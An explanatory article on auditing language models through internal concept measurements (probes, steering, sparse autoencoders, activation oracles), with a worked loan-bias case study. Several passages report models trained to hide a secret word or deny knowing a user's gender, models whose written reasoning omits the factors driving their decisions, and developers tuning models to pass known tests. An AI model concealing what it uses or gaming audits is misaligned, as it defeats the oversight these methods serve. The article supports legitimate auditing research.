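# Auditing a Language Model with Concept-Level Measurements

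## What does it mean to measure a concept inside a language model?

Concept-level auditing is a way of checking what a language model relies on. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to write, answer questions and make decisions, such as which job candidates to interview. While it runs, the model turns text into long lists of numbers. An auditor with access to those numbers can look for patterns that correspond to an idea a person would recognise, such as gender, debt or academic merit, and then test whether the model handles that idea as it should.

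*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" to mean a structured evaluation of how well a system meets specific criteria. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) explains its audit method with the example of a bank that gives a language model a written profile of a loan applicant. The model answers "Good" or "Bad" for credit risk, and the bank requires that the applicant's gender not affect the answer.

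### Why auditors look inside

The obvious check is to change "he" to "she" in a profile and see whether the answer changes. This needs only black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Casper and colleagues contrast it with white-box access, which lets the auditor see the model's weights and internal numbers and modify the model. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as when the auditor also sees the probability of each possible next word.

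One argument against relying on black-box tests is that no one can try every possible input, so the results depend on which inputs evaluators consider relevant. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) applies the point about coverage to safety testing, where results depend heavily on which prompting techniques the evaluator uses.

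Gender is a hard case for input tests. If a job requires a PhD, Cyberey and colleagues point out, the auditor can run through a short list of education levels. No such list covers the ways a profile can signal gender, which include pronouns but also occupations and turns of phrase that correlate with it. A model whose output doesn't change with the pronoun may still respond to these other cues.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a bias test can be correct for its own prompts and still easily miss bias that appears in more realistic ones. They gave models résumés that differed only in the candidate's apparent race or gender, together with an instruction not to discriminate. With the short prompts used in earlier studies, the models showed very little bias. When Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer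 might include, such as a company name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Bias also appeared on anonymised résumés when the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network.

Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably reveal which concepts affect its decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models from 2025 decide on 2,500 synthetic loan applications and write out their reasoning. Another language model proposed concepts that might affect the decisions and wrote paired versions of each application, one with the concept added or strengthened and one with it removed or weakened. Five of the seven models approved women more often, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, but their written reasoning mostly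 left out gender. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 percentage points more often, and when the two versions of an application led to different decisions, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one such pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one answer and an acceptable risk in the other.

That study also shows the value of black-box testing, since it found all this without examining a model's internals. It shares the limit that Casper and colleagues describe, which is that the procedure can find only biases that a person or a model has proposed.

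How much internal access adds depends on the job. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with varying access, numbers of queries and computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access when the auditor was estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access was decisive for detecting a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. Both results come from small classifiers trained on synthetic data, so they are only a rough guide to language models. Still, a bank that wants to measure a known gap on a known kind of application should probably ask for more queries first. Internal readings are worth taking when the auditor does not know which wordings express the concept, or has reason to distrust the answers.

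### From text to a prediction

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position, partly using information from other positions. The list for "she" in a loan profile therefore comes to reflect the sentences around it. The list at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation, and is written *h*. In current models it often holds several thousand numbers.

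To make a prediction, the model compares the last hidden state with a learned list of weights for every token it could produce next. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the score for token *y* is

$$\ell_y = h^{\top} W_y,$$

which means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This raw score is the logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities, and only the differences between logits matter. Suppose "Good" and "Bad" are the only possible answers, with logits of 2.0 and 1.0. The model then gives "Good" a probability of about 73%. Anything that adds 1.0 to the logit for "Bad" makes the decision a coin toss. The influence of a concept on a decision can therefore take the form of a plain number, the amount it adds to or subtracts from a logit.

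A model has a separate hidden state for every position and every layer, so there is no single gender reading. Karvonen and Marks average over all positions in the text. Cyberey and colleagues use a validation set to pick one layer. Two auditors who choose different positions or layers can get different readings from the same model on the same profile.

### What counts as a concept

A single number in the list rarely stands for a concept like gender. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that a single neuron, the smallest computing unit in a layer, often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. A model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Auditors therefore look for patterns across the whole hidden state. The simplest such pattern is a direction, which is a fixed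 set of amounts by which the numbers go up or down as the concept grows stronger.

Madsen and colleagues, in their report on a model named Steerling-8B, define a concept as a model variable paired with a semantic card. The variable is something the model computes with, such as a direction or a single dimension. It must take part in producing the output, and changing it must be a way to change the model's behaviour. The card explains the concept to human readers through a short label, a one-sentence description and a set of characteristic words. Concepts can be as broad as politics or as narrow as the counting of ranked-choice ballots, and they include qualities such as a formal tone as well as topics. For any concept, a knowledgeable person, given enough context, could tell whether it is present in a piece of text.

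This definition is stricter than common usage. Feldhus and Kopf use "concept" for a human-understandable description of a pattern the model has learned, whether or not the pattern affects the output. The stricter definition is more useful to an auditor because it shows that a reading can be wrong in two ways. The variable may not affect the prediction, or it may affect the prediction but the card describes it badly. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

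### Four ways to get a reading

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from hidden states. To build one for gender, the auditor collects profiles with known gender, records the model's hidden state *h* for each, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b*, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, matches the labels. For a new applicant, the output might be 0.94 for "female". Probes take little compute and are often very accurate. But as Madsen and colleagues stress, high accuracy shows that the information can be decoded from the hidden state, and the model may not use that information in its prediction.

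A concept direction can come from simple subtraction. Karvonen and Marks run the model on two sets of texts that differ in gender, average the hidden states within each set, and take the difference:

$$d = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}.$$

They divide each entry by how much it normally varies, so that a few noisy entries do not dominate, and scale the result to length one. The auditor then scores a new profile by measuring how far its hidden state lies along this direction from the midpoint between the two averages. The score is a signed number, say 0.8 to the female side. Cyberey and colleagues use a variant that needs no human labels. It first subtracts the average hidden state of neutral texts, then weights each text by how strongly the model's next-word probabilities lean towards female or male words. They then scale the direction so that values from −1 to 1 correspond to the range of leanings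 the model shows.

With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor does not choose the concept in advance. The method trains a separate network to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the general form: an encoder computes a list of strengths *z* from *h*, a decoder rebuilds the hidden state as

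$$\hat{h} = b + Dz,$$

and training penalises both the rebuilding error and the use of too many entries. Here *D* is the dictionary, and each of its columns is a feature. Labels come afterwards. Typically another language model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and writes a phrase such as "legal clauses". The output for a loan profile is then a short list, perhaps "repayment schedules 3.9, legal clauses 2.2, female pronouns 1.1", with every other feature at zero. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat each label as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They also warn against taking a zero to mean that the concept is absent, because the dictionary may have split it over several features or folded it into a more specialised one.

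A concept bottleneck changes the model itself. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020: the network must first score a list of named concepts, and it computes its answer from those scores. Because a fixed list never captures everything in the input, later versions add an unnamed channel for the rest. In a language model with an additive bottleneck, as Madsen and colleagues describe it, each logit splits into parts,

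$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where *φ*<sub>c</sub>(*y*) is the contribution of concept *c* and *ρ*(*y*) is the residual that no concept accounts for. The logit of 2.0 for "Good" might break down into income +1.6, steady employment +0.9, debt −0.8, gender 0.0 and a residual of +0.3. These figures measure something the other methods leave out, namely how much each concept added to the answer. The drawback is that someone has to train the model this way. The bank's auditor can fit a probe to a model that already exists, but cannot read a bottleneck that nobody built.

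### Descriptions in free text

Researchers have also trained language models to describe hidden states in ordinary sentences. In 2024 Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about hidden states, and activation oracles extend that work to a wider range of questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert hidden states from the model under study at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question like "Is this a positive sentiment?". The bank's auditor could ask whether the applicant is a woman and get "yes" or "no" back. In a similar test, the models under study had been trained to tailor their answers to a user of one gender while denying that they had any information about the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender more often than earlier white-box tools. On a harder test, naming a secret word that a model hints at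 but never writes, it succeeded 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

An oracle's answers need careful interpretation because the oracle is itself a trained model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the hidden state and answer from that text, as any reader could. Training can also give an oracle blind spots. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on hidden states from models that were hiding a particular word, expecting the oracles to become especially good at detecting it. In the clearest condition, these oracles named the word they were trained on 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an oracle without that training. Probes could still detect the word inside the failing oracles. An oracle's "no" is therefore weak evidence that a concept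 is absent.

A natural-language autoencoder describes a hidden state without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together: a verbalizer that turns a hidden state into a short English text, and a reconstructor that rebuilds the hidden state from that text alone. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the more closely the rebuilt state matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes English as taking the place of a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary. When applied to a model partway through a rhyming couplet, the method produced text about a rabbit before the model had written the word. The reconstructions in the study captured 60 to 80% of the variation in hidden states, so the text left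 out a good part of each state.

The texts also contain false claims. One described the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a passage that did not contain it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore advises reading the texts for recurring themes and confirming findings by other methods. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made checkable claims substantially more accurate by rewarding true ones in a short final phase of training. They also found that the descriptions carry real information, since the open model Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the writer's essay.

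Free text is most useful to the bank at the start, when the auditor is still working out which concepts to test. A paragraph that mentions gender has no scale or threshold, so such paragraphs are hard to compare across ten thousand applicants.

### Measuring, auditing and controlling

The same gender direction can serve three different purposes, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another. One purpose is to measure how strongly the concept is present. A high reading on a loan profile is not a fault in itself, because a model has to represent gender somewhere to write correct pronouns.

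An audit checks whether a model meets a stated requirement. Cyberey and colleagues therefore first specify where and how the model will be used and which concepts should or should not affect its answers. For example, gender should not affect a credit rating, but an applicant's education should affect a college admissions decision. They then extract a direction for the concept, push the model's hidden states along it and record how the predictions change. The model passes the gender requirement if its average sensitivity to gender stays below a threshold set as negligible. Pushing the hidden states is necessary because the requirement concerns whether the answer changes when the concept does, and measurements of an undisturbed model cannot establish that.

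Controlling means testing whether someone can change the model's prediction through the concept. Karvonen and Marks use a form of steering that shifts each hidden state to the midpoint between the two gender averages while the model runs. A successful edit can help a bank make fairer decisions, but it doesn't prove how the model reached its earlier ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route that was inactive before the edit.

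## How can an auditor tell whether a prediction depends on a concept?

A probe can identify the applicant's gender in 99 profiles out of 100 even if the credit model doesn't use gender when it rates the loan. The auditor needs a different kind of test to find out whether gender makes "Bad" more likely.

### Detectable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task in which knowing the tense of a sentence could not help. The models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They were trained only on the roughly 70,000 pairs from a standard dataset in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the right answer. Probes still recovered tense from these models about as well as from models trained on ordinary data. For one network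 the accuracies were 82.8% and 82.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Results for singular versus plural were similar.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. The models started with embeddings already trained on other text. When they started with random embeddings instead, probes recovered tense only 61 to 63% of the time, which is still better than guessing. In another test, Ravichander and colleagues scattered the letter "c" at random through artificial strings. Probes could detect the letter even though it was irrelevant to the task, but networks with smaller hidden states retained less information about it. Current language models have much larger hidden states and start from far more text, so an auditor should expect to find plenty of information that a given decision does not use.

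On this evidence, a probe that fails to find a concept may be more informative than one that finds it, since a model can hardly use a concept it doesn't represent. But a probe can also fail because the auditor had too few examples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) analyzes this as a problem of statistical power and derives a threshold for when a probe's failure to find a bias is meaningful.

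A more direct approach is to delete the concept and see whether the prediction changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the hidden state, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated both steps until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then finished its prediction from the edited hidden state. Because any large deletion does some damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In another check, they gave BERT the property back explicitly to test whether its absence had caused the drop in performance.

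In the main experiment, the words BERT had to predict were included in its input, so its accuracy was 94% before anything was deleted. Probes detected the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, yet deleting this information left word prediction at 94%. Probes detected detailed parts of speech only slightly better, but deleting that information cut word prediction to 12%, while random deletion cut it to 56%. Across the six properties tested, how accurately probes detected a property did not correlate with how important it was for the prediction.

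Elazar and colleagues got the phrase result by deleting phrase boundaries at the end of the network. But when they hid the words from BERT and deleted the boundaries from its middle layers instead, predictions got somewhat worse. A model can use a concept early on and no longer need it by the last step.

Later work has corrected the size of these effects. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the experiments and found that in two of them random deletion hurt BERT more than targeted deletion did. The original method removed too much. It deleted 779 directions to remove grammatical relations between words, and word prediction accuracy fell to 9%. A simpler method, which compares the average hidden state for each label with the average for the others, needed to delete only 41 directions.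 Accuracy then fell to 79%, while deleting 41 random directions barely changed it. With LEACE, which provably removes every linear trace of the concept, accuracy was 87%. So BERT does use grammatical relations, but an auditor who relied on the 9% figure would have greatly exaggerated how much.

The gap between presence and use also appears in newer models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) reports directions for categories such as "mammal" or "part of France". In Qwen3 14B, these directions identified the right category for an organism 80% of the time, but subtracting one category's direction and adding another's made the model favour the new category in only 12% of cases. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. A failed edit is weaker evidence than the past-tense experiment, because the model might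 use the same information in a form these directions miss.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) studies toxicity and truthfulness in two small models and traces the separation between what a probe measures and what the output depends on to particular components. Some components contributed to a probe's score but not to the output. Switching them off changed no outputs in three of the four combinations of model and concept, and a quarter of outputs in the fourth. Switching off components that contributed only to the output changed it every time but hardly moved the probe's score, so an auditor watching the probe would have missed the change.

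### Tests of dependence

Most tests of dependence change the concept and compare the model's predictions with and without the change. They differ in where the auditor makes the change and how large it is. Below, *ℓ* is the logit for "Bad", with the logit for "Good" held fixed. The gender direction, *v*, is scaled so that one step along it is the difference between a man and an otherwise identical woman.

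The simplest test edits the text:

$$\Delta_{\text{text}} = \ell(x_{\text{woman}}) - \ell(x_{\text{man}}).$$

This test shows whether the rating would have been different if the profile had described someone of another gender, which is what an applicant would ask. Like any black-box test, it covers only the words the auditor thought to change.

When the model writes a paragraph instead of "Good" or "Bad", there is no single logit to compare. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, address this with a method named ConceptX. It picks out the content words in a prompt and replaces various combinations of them with neutral words or antonyms, or simply removes them. The model answers each altered prompt. A separate program turns every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and ConceptX measures how similar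 that list is to the one for a target text *t*:

$$v(S) = \cos\big(\mathrm{Emb}(f(S)),\ \mathrm{Emb}(t)\big).$$

Here *S* is the set of concept words left in place and *f*(*S*) is the model's answer. A word's importance is the average similarity between *f*(*S*) and a target when the word is present, minus the average when it is absent. The target can be the original answer, or an aspect such as "woman" if the auditor wants to know which words push answers toward it.

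Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX on 240 instructions, each ending in "You are a woman." or "You are a man." and chosen to provoke stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of cases for all three models, compared with fewer than 10% for an earlier method that scores every token. It ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often when the target was "woman" or "man" as when the target was the original answer.

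ConceptX's ranks, though, only compare words within the same prompt, so the top-ranked word may still have a small effect. ConceptX also skips function words such as "not". In a sentiment test, the model Gemma-3-4B relied on such words, and the token method found the influential word more reliably than ConceptX did. ConceptX also treats a concept as a word in the prompt, so, like other text edits, it misses gender conveyed by a turn of phrase, where there is no single word to replace.

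With access to hidden states, the auditor can change the concept itself. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method of this kind for image classifiers, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, train a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of the two sets, and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary. They then compute how fast the logit rises for a tiny step along that direction:

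$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\ell(h + \epsilon v) - \ell(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla \ell(h) \cdot v.$$

This is a directional derivative. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive. A score of 0.9 means that for 90% of the pictures, a nudge towards stripes would make "zebra" more likely.

Since any random set of pictures also yields a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its score differs reliably from 0.5. To check the method against a known answer, they trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, some right and some wrong, then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps, pictures that highlight influential pixels,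 identified the more important cue 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

The score records only the sign of the effect. If being a woman raised the "Bad" logit by 0.001 for every applicant, the score would be 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the derivatives, which is better for auditing a loan model. But a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change. As Madsen and colleagues point out, people usually care about a substantial change, and the derivative predicts its effect only where the model's response is roughly linear.

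Steering over a range of strengths deals with this by taking larger steps. Cyberey and colleagues remove or neutralise the explicit gender words in a profile, cancel whatever gender reading remains in the hidden state, and then add the direction back at a chosen strength *λ*:

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat{v} + \lambda v, \qquad \rho = (h - \bar{h}_0)\cdot\hat{v}.$$

The vector *v̂* is *v* scaled to length one, and *h̄*₀ is the average hidden state for neutral texts. Every applicant therefore starts from the same gender reading. The auditor runs the model at eleven strengths from −1, the masculine end, to 1, the feminine end, and fits a straight line to the predictions. The slope estimates how much the prediction changes per unit of gender. In simulated credit and court decisions, this method often revealed more bias than editing the text did. Plotting the individual points also helps, because the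 slope can be zero when the model makes the same prediction at both ends but a different one in the middle.

Removing the concept answers a slightly different question, namely how the model would decide without it. The auditor can apply the midpoint edit of Karvonen and Marks, with *m* the point halfway between the two gender averages, and record the change:

$$h^{\neg C} = h - \big((h - m)\cdot\hat{v}\big)\,\hat{v}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}} = \ell(h) - \ell(h^{\neg C}).$$

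A model may use a concept even when the measured effect of removing it is near zero. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a model may have several routes to the same answer, so blocking one has little effect even though the model normally uses it. Later layers can also rebuild what the auditor deleted. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers of BERT while leaving the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it. A credit model could likewise recover gender from an occupation mentioned elsewhere in the profile.

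The last test needs no edit. If the final hidden state is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its reading *a*<sub>c</sub>, plus a remainder, then each concept's contribution to the logit is

$$\phi_c = a_c\,(v_c \cdot W_{\text{Bad}}),$$

where *W*<sub>Bad</sub> holds the model's weights for "Bad". The contribution covers only the last step and leaves out anything gender did in earlier layers.

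### Direct and total effects

A small invented model shows how much that omission can matter. Let gender be 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. At the last layer the model computes

$$\ell = 2 \times \text{debt} + 0.5 \times \text{gender}.$$

An earlier layer has already formed the debt estimate, and it raises that estimate by 0.3 for a woman whose profile lists exactly the same debts:

$$\text{debt} = \text{stated debt} + 0.3 \times \text{gender}.$$

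Putting the second line into the first gives

$$\ell = 2 \times \text{stated debt} + (0.5 + 2 \times 0.3) \times \text{gender} = 2 \times \text{stated debt} + 1.1 \times \text{gender}.$$

The direct effect of gender, measured at the last step with the debt estimate held fixed, is 0.5. The total effect is 1.1 because it also includes the 0.6 that passes through the debt estimate. An auditor's answer depends on which test they use and which layer they apply it to.

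| Test | Change made before the debt estimate | Change or reading at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the profile from man to woman | 1.1 | not applicable |
| Derivative along the gender direction | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Slope over steering strengths | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Reduction in the gap between a man and a matching woman when gender is removed | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Contribution of gender to a woman's logit | not applicable | 0.5 |
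| TCAV score | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the direct and total effects is large enough to change decisions. If "Good" and "Bad" are equally likely for a man, the direct effect alone would raise the probability of "Bad" to 62% for a woman with the same profile, while the total effect would raise it to 75%. Removing gender at the last layer would leave a gap of 0.6 between them, all of it labeled "debt".

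An auditor who read only the contributions could easily miss gender's effect on the debt reading. If a man and a woman both have a stated debt of 1, debt contributes 2.0 to the man's logit and 2.6 to the woman's. A debt contribution of 2.6 looks legitimate on a loan application, so the auditor would see the problem only by comparing the debt readings of two people who owe the same amount. Even if the model gave gender no weight at the last step, making gender's own contribution zero, gender would still add 0.6 to every woman's logit through the debt reading.

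In related work on image networks, Kim and colleagues observed that scores from layers near the logits represent more direct influence on the prediction than scores from lower layers do. An auditor who wants to measure the total effect of gender should therefore intervene before the model has used gender to form other estimates. No one knows exactly where that happens in a real model, so it makes sense to repeat the test at several layers and compare the results with the effects of editing the text.

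The values in the table depend on two assumptions. The first is that editing the profile changes the gender reading by a full unit. If changing the pronoun moved the reading by only 0.4, because a first name still indicated the other gender, the text edit would return 0.44. The second is that the gender direction changes only gender. Suppose the auditor builds the direction by subtracting the average last-layer state for men from the average for matching women. Those averages differ by 1 in gender and by 0.3 in the debt estimate, so a step along the direction changes both, and the last-layer test returns 1.1. Whether a test measures the direct or the total effect therefore depends on the direction as well as the layer.

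Effects can also cancel out. If the earlier layer lowered women's debt estimate by 0.25, the total effect would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The model would then give matching men and women the same ratings even though it uses gender twice. Whether the bank should accept this depends on whether its rule forbids unequal outcomes or any use of gender.

### Invariance and dependence requirements

Cyberey and colleagues turn such rules into two kinds of requirement on the average slope *S̄*. Under an invariance requirement, the prediction should hardly change with the concept:

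$$|\bar{S}| \le \varepsilon.$$

This suits gender in a credit rating. Under a dependence requirement, the concept should make a real difference, as debt should in the same rating:

$$|\bar{S}| \ge \varepsilon.$$

The tolerance *ε* can differ from case to case. A model that barely responds to debt may fail the dependence requirement even though a response of the same size to gender would be too large.

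As written, the dependence formula ignores the sign of the slope, so a model that treated heavy debt as a reason to lend would pass. The auditor should also specify which way the prediction must move. The invariance formula uses an average, in which opposite effects can cancel. If moving towards "woman" raised the risk for half the applicants and lowered it by the same amount for the rest, the average would be zero. Checking the slopes for individual applicants, or at least for groups such as the self-employed, would expose this.

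Measuring the model cannot determine what *ε* should be. In the example, a tolerance of 0.6 would pass the model on its last-layer reading but fail it on its total effect. The same change in a logit also affects applicants differently. Adding 0.5 to the logit raises one applicant's chance of "Bad" from 50% to 62%, and another's from 2% to 3.3%. A bank with mostly borderline applicants therefore has reason to set a stricter tolerance than one with mostly clear cases.

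The tolerance is easier to judge as a number of people. If 5,000 women apply and gender raises their rate of "Bad" ratings by one percentage point, about 50 more of them get a bad rating. The bank, its regulator and the applicants may disagree about whether that is negligible, and they may judge it differently for a system that only chooses advertisements. The auditor can report the slope and its margin of error, but someone has to take responsibility for the tolerance, preferably before seeing the result. The model should pass only if the whole margin of error lies within the tolerance, because a small audit can fail to find an effect without showing that the effect is small.

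### Edits outside the model's normal range

Any test that changes a hidden state risks producing one unlike those the model has had to process. Suppose gender readings on real profiles run from 0 to 1 and the auditor steers to 10. The formula in the example predicts a logit change of 11, but a real model may respond quite differently, and the auditor would learn little from that response about how the model treats actual applicants. For an explanation to be valid, Madsen and colleagues require edits to stay within the states that training has prepared the model to handle. One way to do this is to use only concept values that occur in practice.

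Cyberey and colleagues limit their steering to the range of readings in a set of validation texts, though they acknowledge that these texts may not resemble the inputs in a real audit. Even when the gender reading stays within that range, the model's state as a whole may still be unnatural. For example, a strongly feminine reading at one layer may never occur without steering when the profile uses "he" throughout. Cyberey and colleagues reduce this conflict by removing explicit gender words from the text.

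Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend several checks, including edits that should change nothing, random edits of the same size, and replacement values taken from real text. Sakata and colleagues tested random edits in Llama 3.1 8B. Category directions produced the intended change in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of equal size. This rules out the possibility that any edit of that size would have produced the change.

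Sparse autoencoders need an extra precaution. Such a network rebuilds the hidden state imperfectly, so if the auditor edits a feature and passes on the rebuilt state, the prediction also reflects the rebuilding error. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula that avoids this by adding only the edited difference to the original state:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

where *z* and *z′* are the feature strengths before and after the edit and *D* is the dictionary. The edited state can still be one the model would never reach by itself.

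## What did an internal audit of simulated loan, court, admissions and medical decisions find?

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans applied the steering test to four simulated decisions: rating a loan applicant, judging a defendant, admitting a student and answering a medical exam question. They also ran the usual black-box test, which changes the text instead. In several cases, changing the text had almost no effect while steering had a large one. For gender, there is fairly good evidence that the black-box test missed a real effect. For race, the two tests often found effects in opposite directions, and the reasons are harder to determine.

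### The credit audit, step by step

The audit has six steps. The first two set the context, in this case the bank's "Good" or "Bad" credit ratings, and the requirement that gender should not affect them.

In the third step the auditor writes test templates. Cyberey and colleagues took 1,000 profiles from a public credit dataset and turned the 20 entries in each, such as savings, housing and length of employment, into text. For the black-box test they fill in the gender line with "female", "male" or "unknown". For the internal test they use only "unknown". The score is the probability of "Bad" as a share of the two permitted answers:

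$$y = \frac{P_{\text{Bad}}}{P_{\text{Good}} + P_{\text{Bad}}}.$$

The fourth step extracts the gender direction, using the label-free method that Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, call the weighted mean difference. They start from sentences that ChatGPT wrote using gender-stereotyped words. In half of them they replace explicit gender terms with neutral ones. They then ask the model which gender a sentence describes and start its reply with words such as "The gender described is". The probabilities of the next token give each sentence *x* a score,

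$$s_x = P_x(\text{female}) - P_x(\text{male}),$$

where "female" covers tokens like "she" and "woman", and "male" covers their counterparts. Sentences that score above 0.05 form the feminine set *F*, those below −0.05 form the masculine set *M*, and the rest are neutral. With *h̄*₀ as the average hidden state of the neutral sentences, the feminine side of the direction is

$$v_F = \frac{\sum_{x \in F} s_x\,(h_x - \bar{h}_0)}{\sum_{x \in F} s_x}.$$

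The method weights each sentence by its score, so three feminine sentences that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get 60%, 33% and 7% of the weight, instead of the third each would get in a plain average. It computes the masculine average the same way, scales both averages to length one, and subtracts the masculine from the feminine. In Llama-3.1-8B, readings along the resulting direction correlated at 0.98 with the model's scores on new sentences, compared with 0.84 for the plain difference in averages.

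The direction captures whatever makes the model answer "female" rather than "male", which may differ from what a person would call feminine. To choose a layer, Cyberey and colleagues check how often the reading has the wrong sign on a separate set of sentences, giving more weight to confident cases. They use the layer with the smallest error, which was layer 25 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The fifth step, steering, requires a scale for its strength. Suppose clearly feminine and clearly masculine validation sentences lie 20 units apart along the direction, and their scores *s* differ by 1.9. One unit of steering strength then moves the hidden state by 20/1.9, or about 10.5 units. Steering each of the 1,000 profiles from the neutral point at eleven strengths gives 11,000 predictions.

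In the last step, the auditor fits a line through the predictions and compares its slope with the tolerance. If the probability of "Bad" fell evenly from 45% at the masculine end to 35% at the feminine end, the slope would be −5 percentage points per unit. Llama-3.1-8B had an average slope of −5.11, but changing the stated gender from male to female lowered that probability by only 0.69 points. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the model would pass the black-box test and fail the internal one. In both tests, the model rated women as better risks.

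The two numbers are in slightly different units. The black-box figure is the full difference between "male" and "female", while the slope covers only half the steering range. Across the full range, the predicted change is about ten points. The slope alone doesn't show how far along that range a real application moves the model.

### Results in the four tasks

Cyberey and colleagues tested three general-purpose open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and added a specialised model for each field where they had one. These are small models by current standards. The table gives the credit results as percentage-point changes in the rate of "Bad" ratings. A negative number means a result in women's favour. The column for names and the second internal column come from later checks.

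| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Internal, main direction | Internal, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B (finance) | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

The paper's appendix swaps Qwen's −1.30 and −1.78, which doesn't affect the argument. Steering does not always reveal more than the text edit, since every approach has roughly the same small effect on Qwen. For the finance model, stating that the applicant is a woman raises the rate of "Bad" ratings, but steering and first names both lower it.

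In the court task, the only evidence is something the defendant said, either in African American English or in the mainstream English of white Americans. Cyberey and colleagues used 500 pairs of sentences and asked each model for a verdict and, separately, for a choice between life imprisonment and death. The dialect and steering tests differed most for Saul-7B, a model for legal text. Switching from mainstream to African American English raised its conviction rate by 2.91 points, while the slope along the race direction was 19.66. Conviction rates rose for speakers of both dialects as the steering moved towards "Black". Effects on death sentences were mostly much smaller, with a slope of 3.81 for Saul-7B and practically zero for Qwen.

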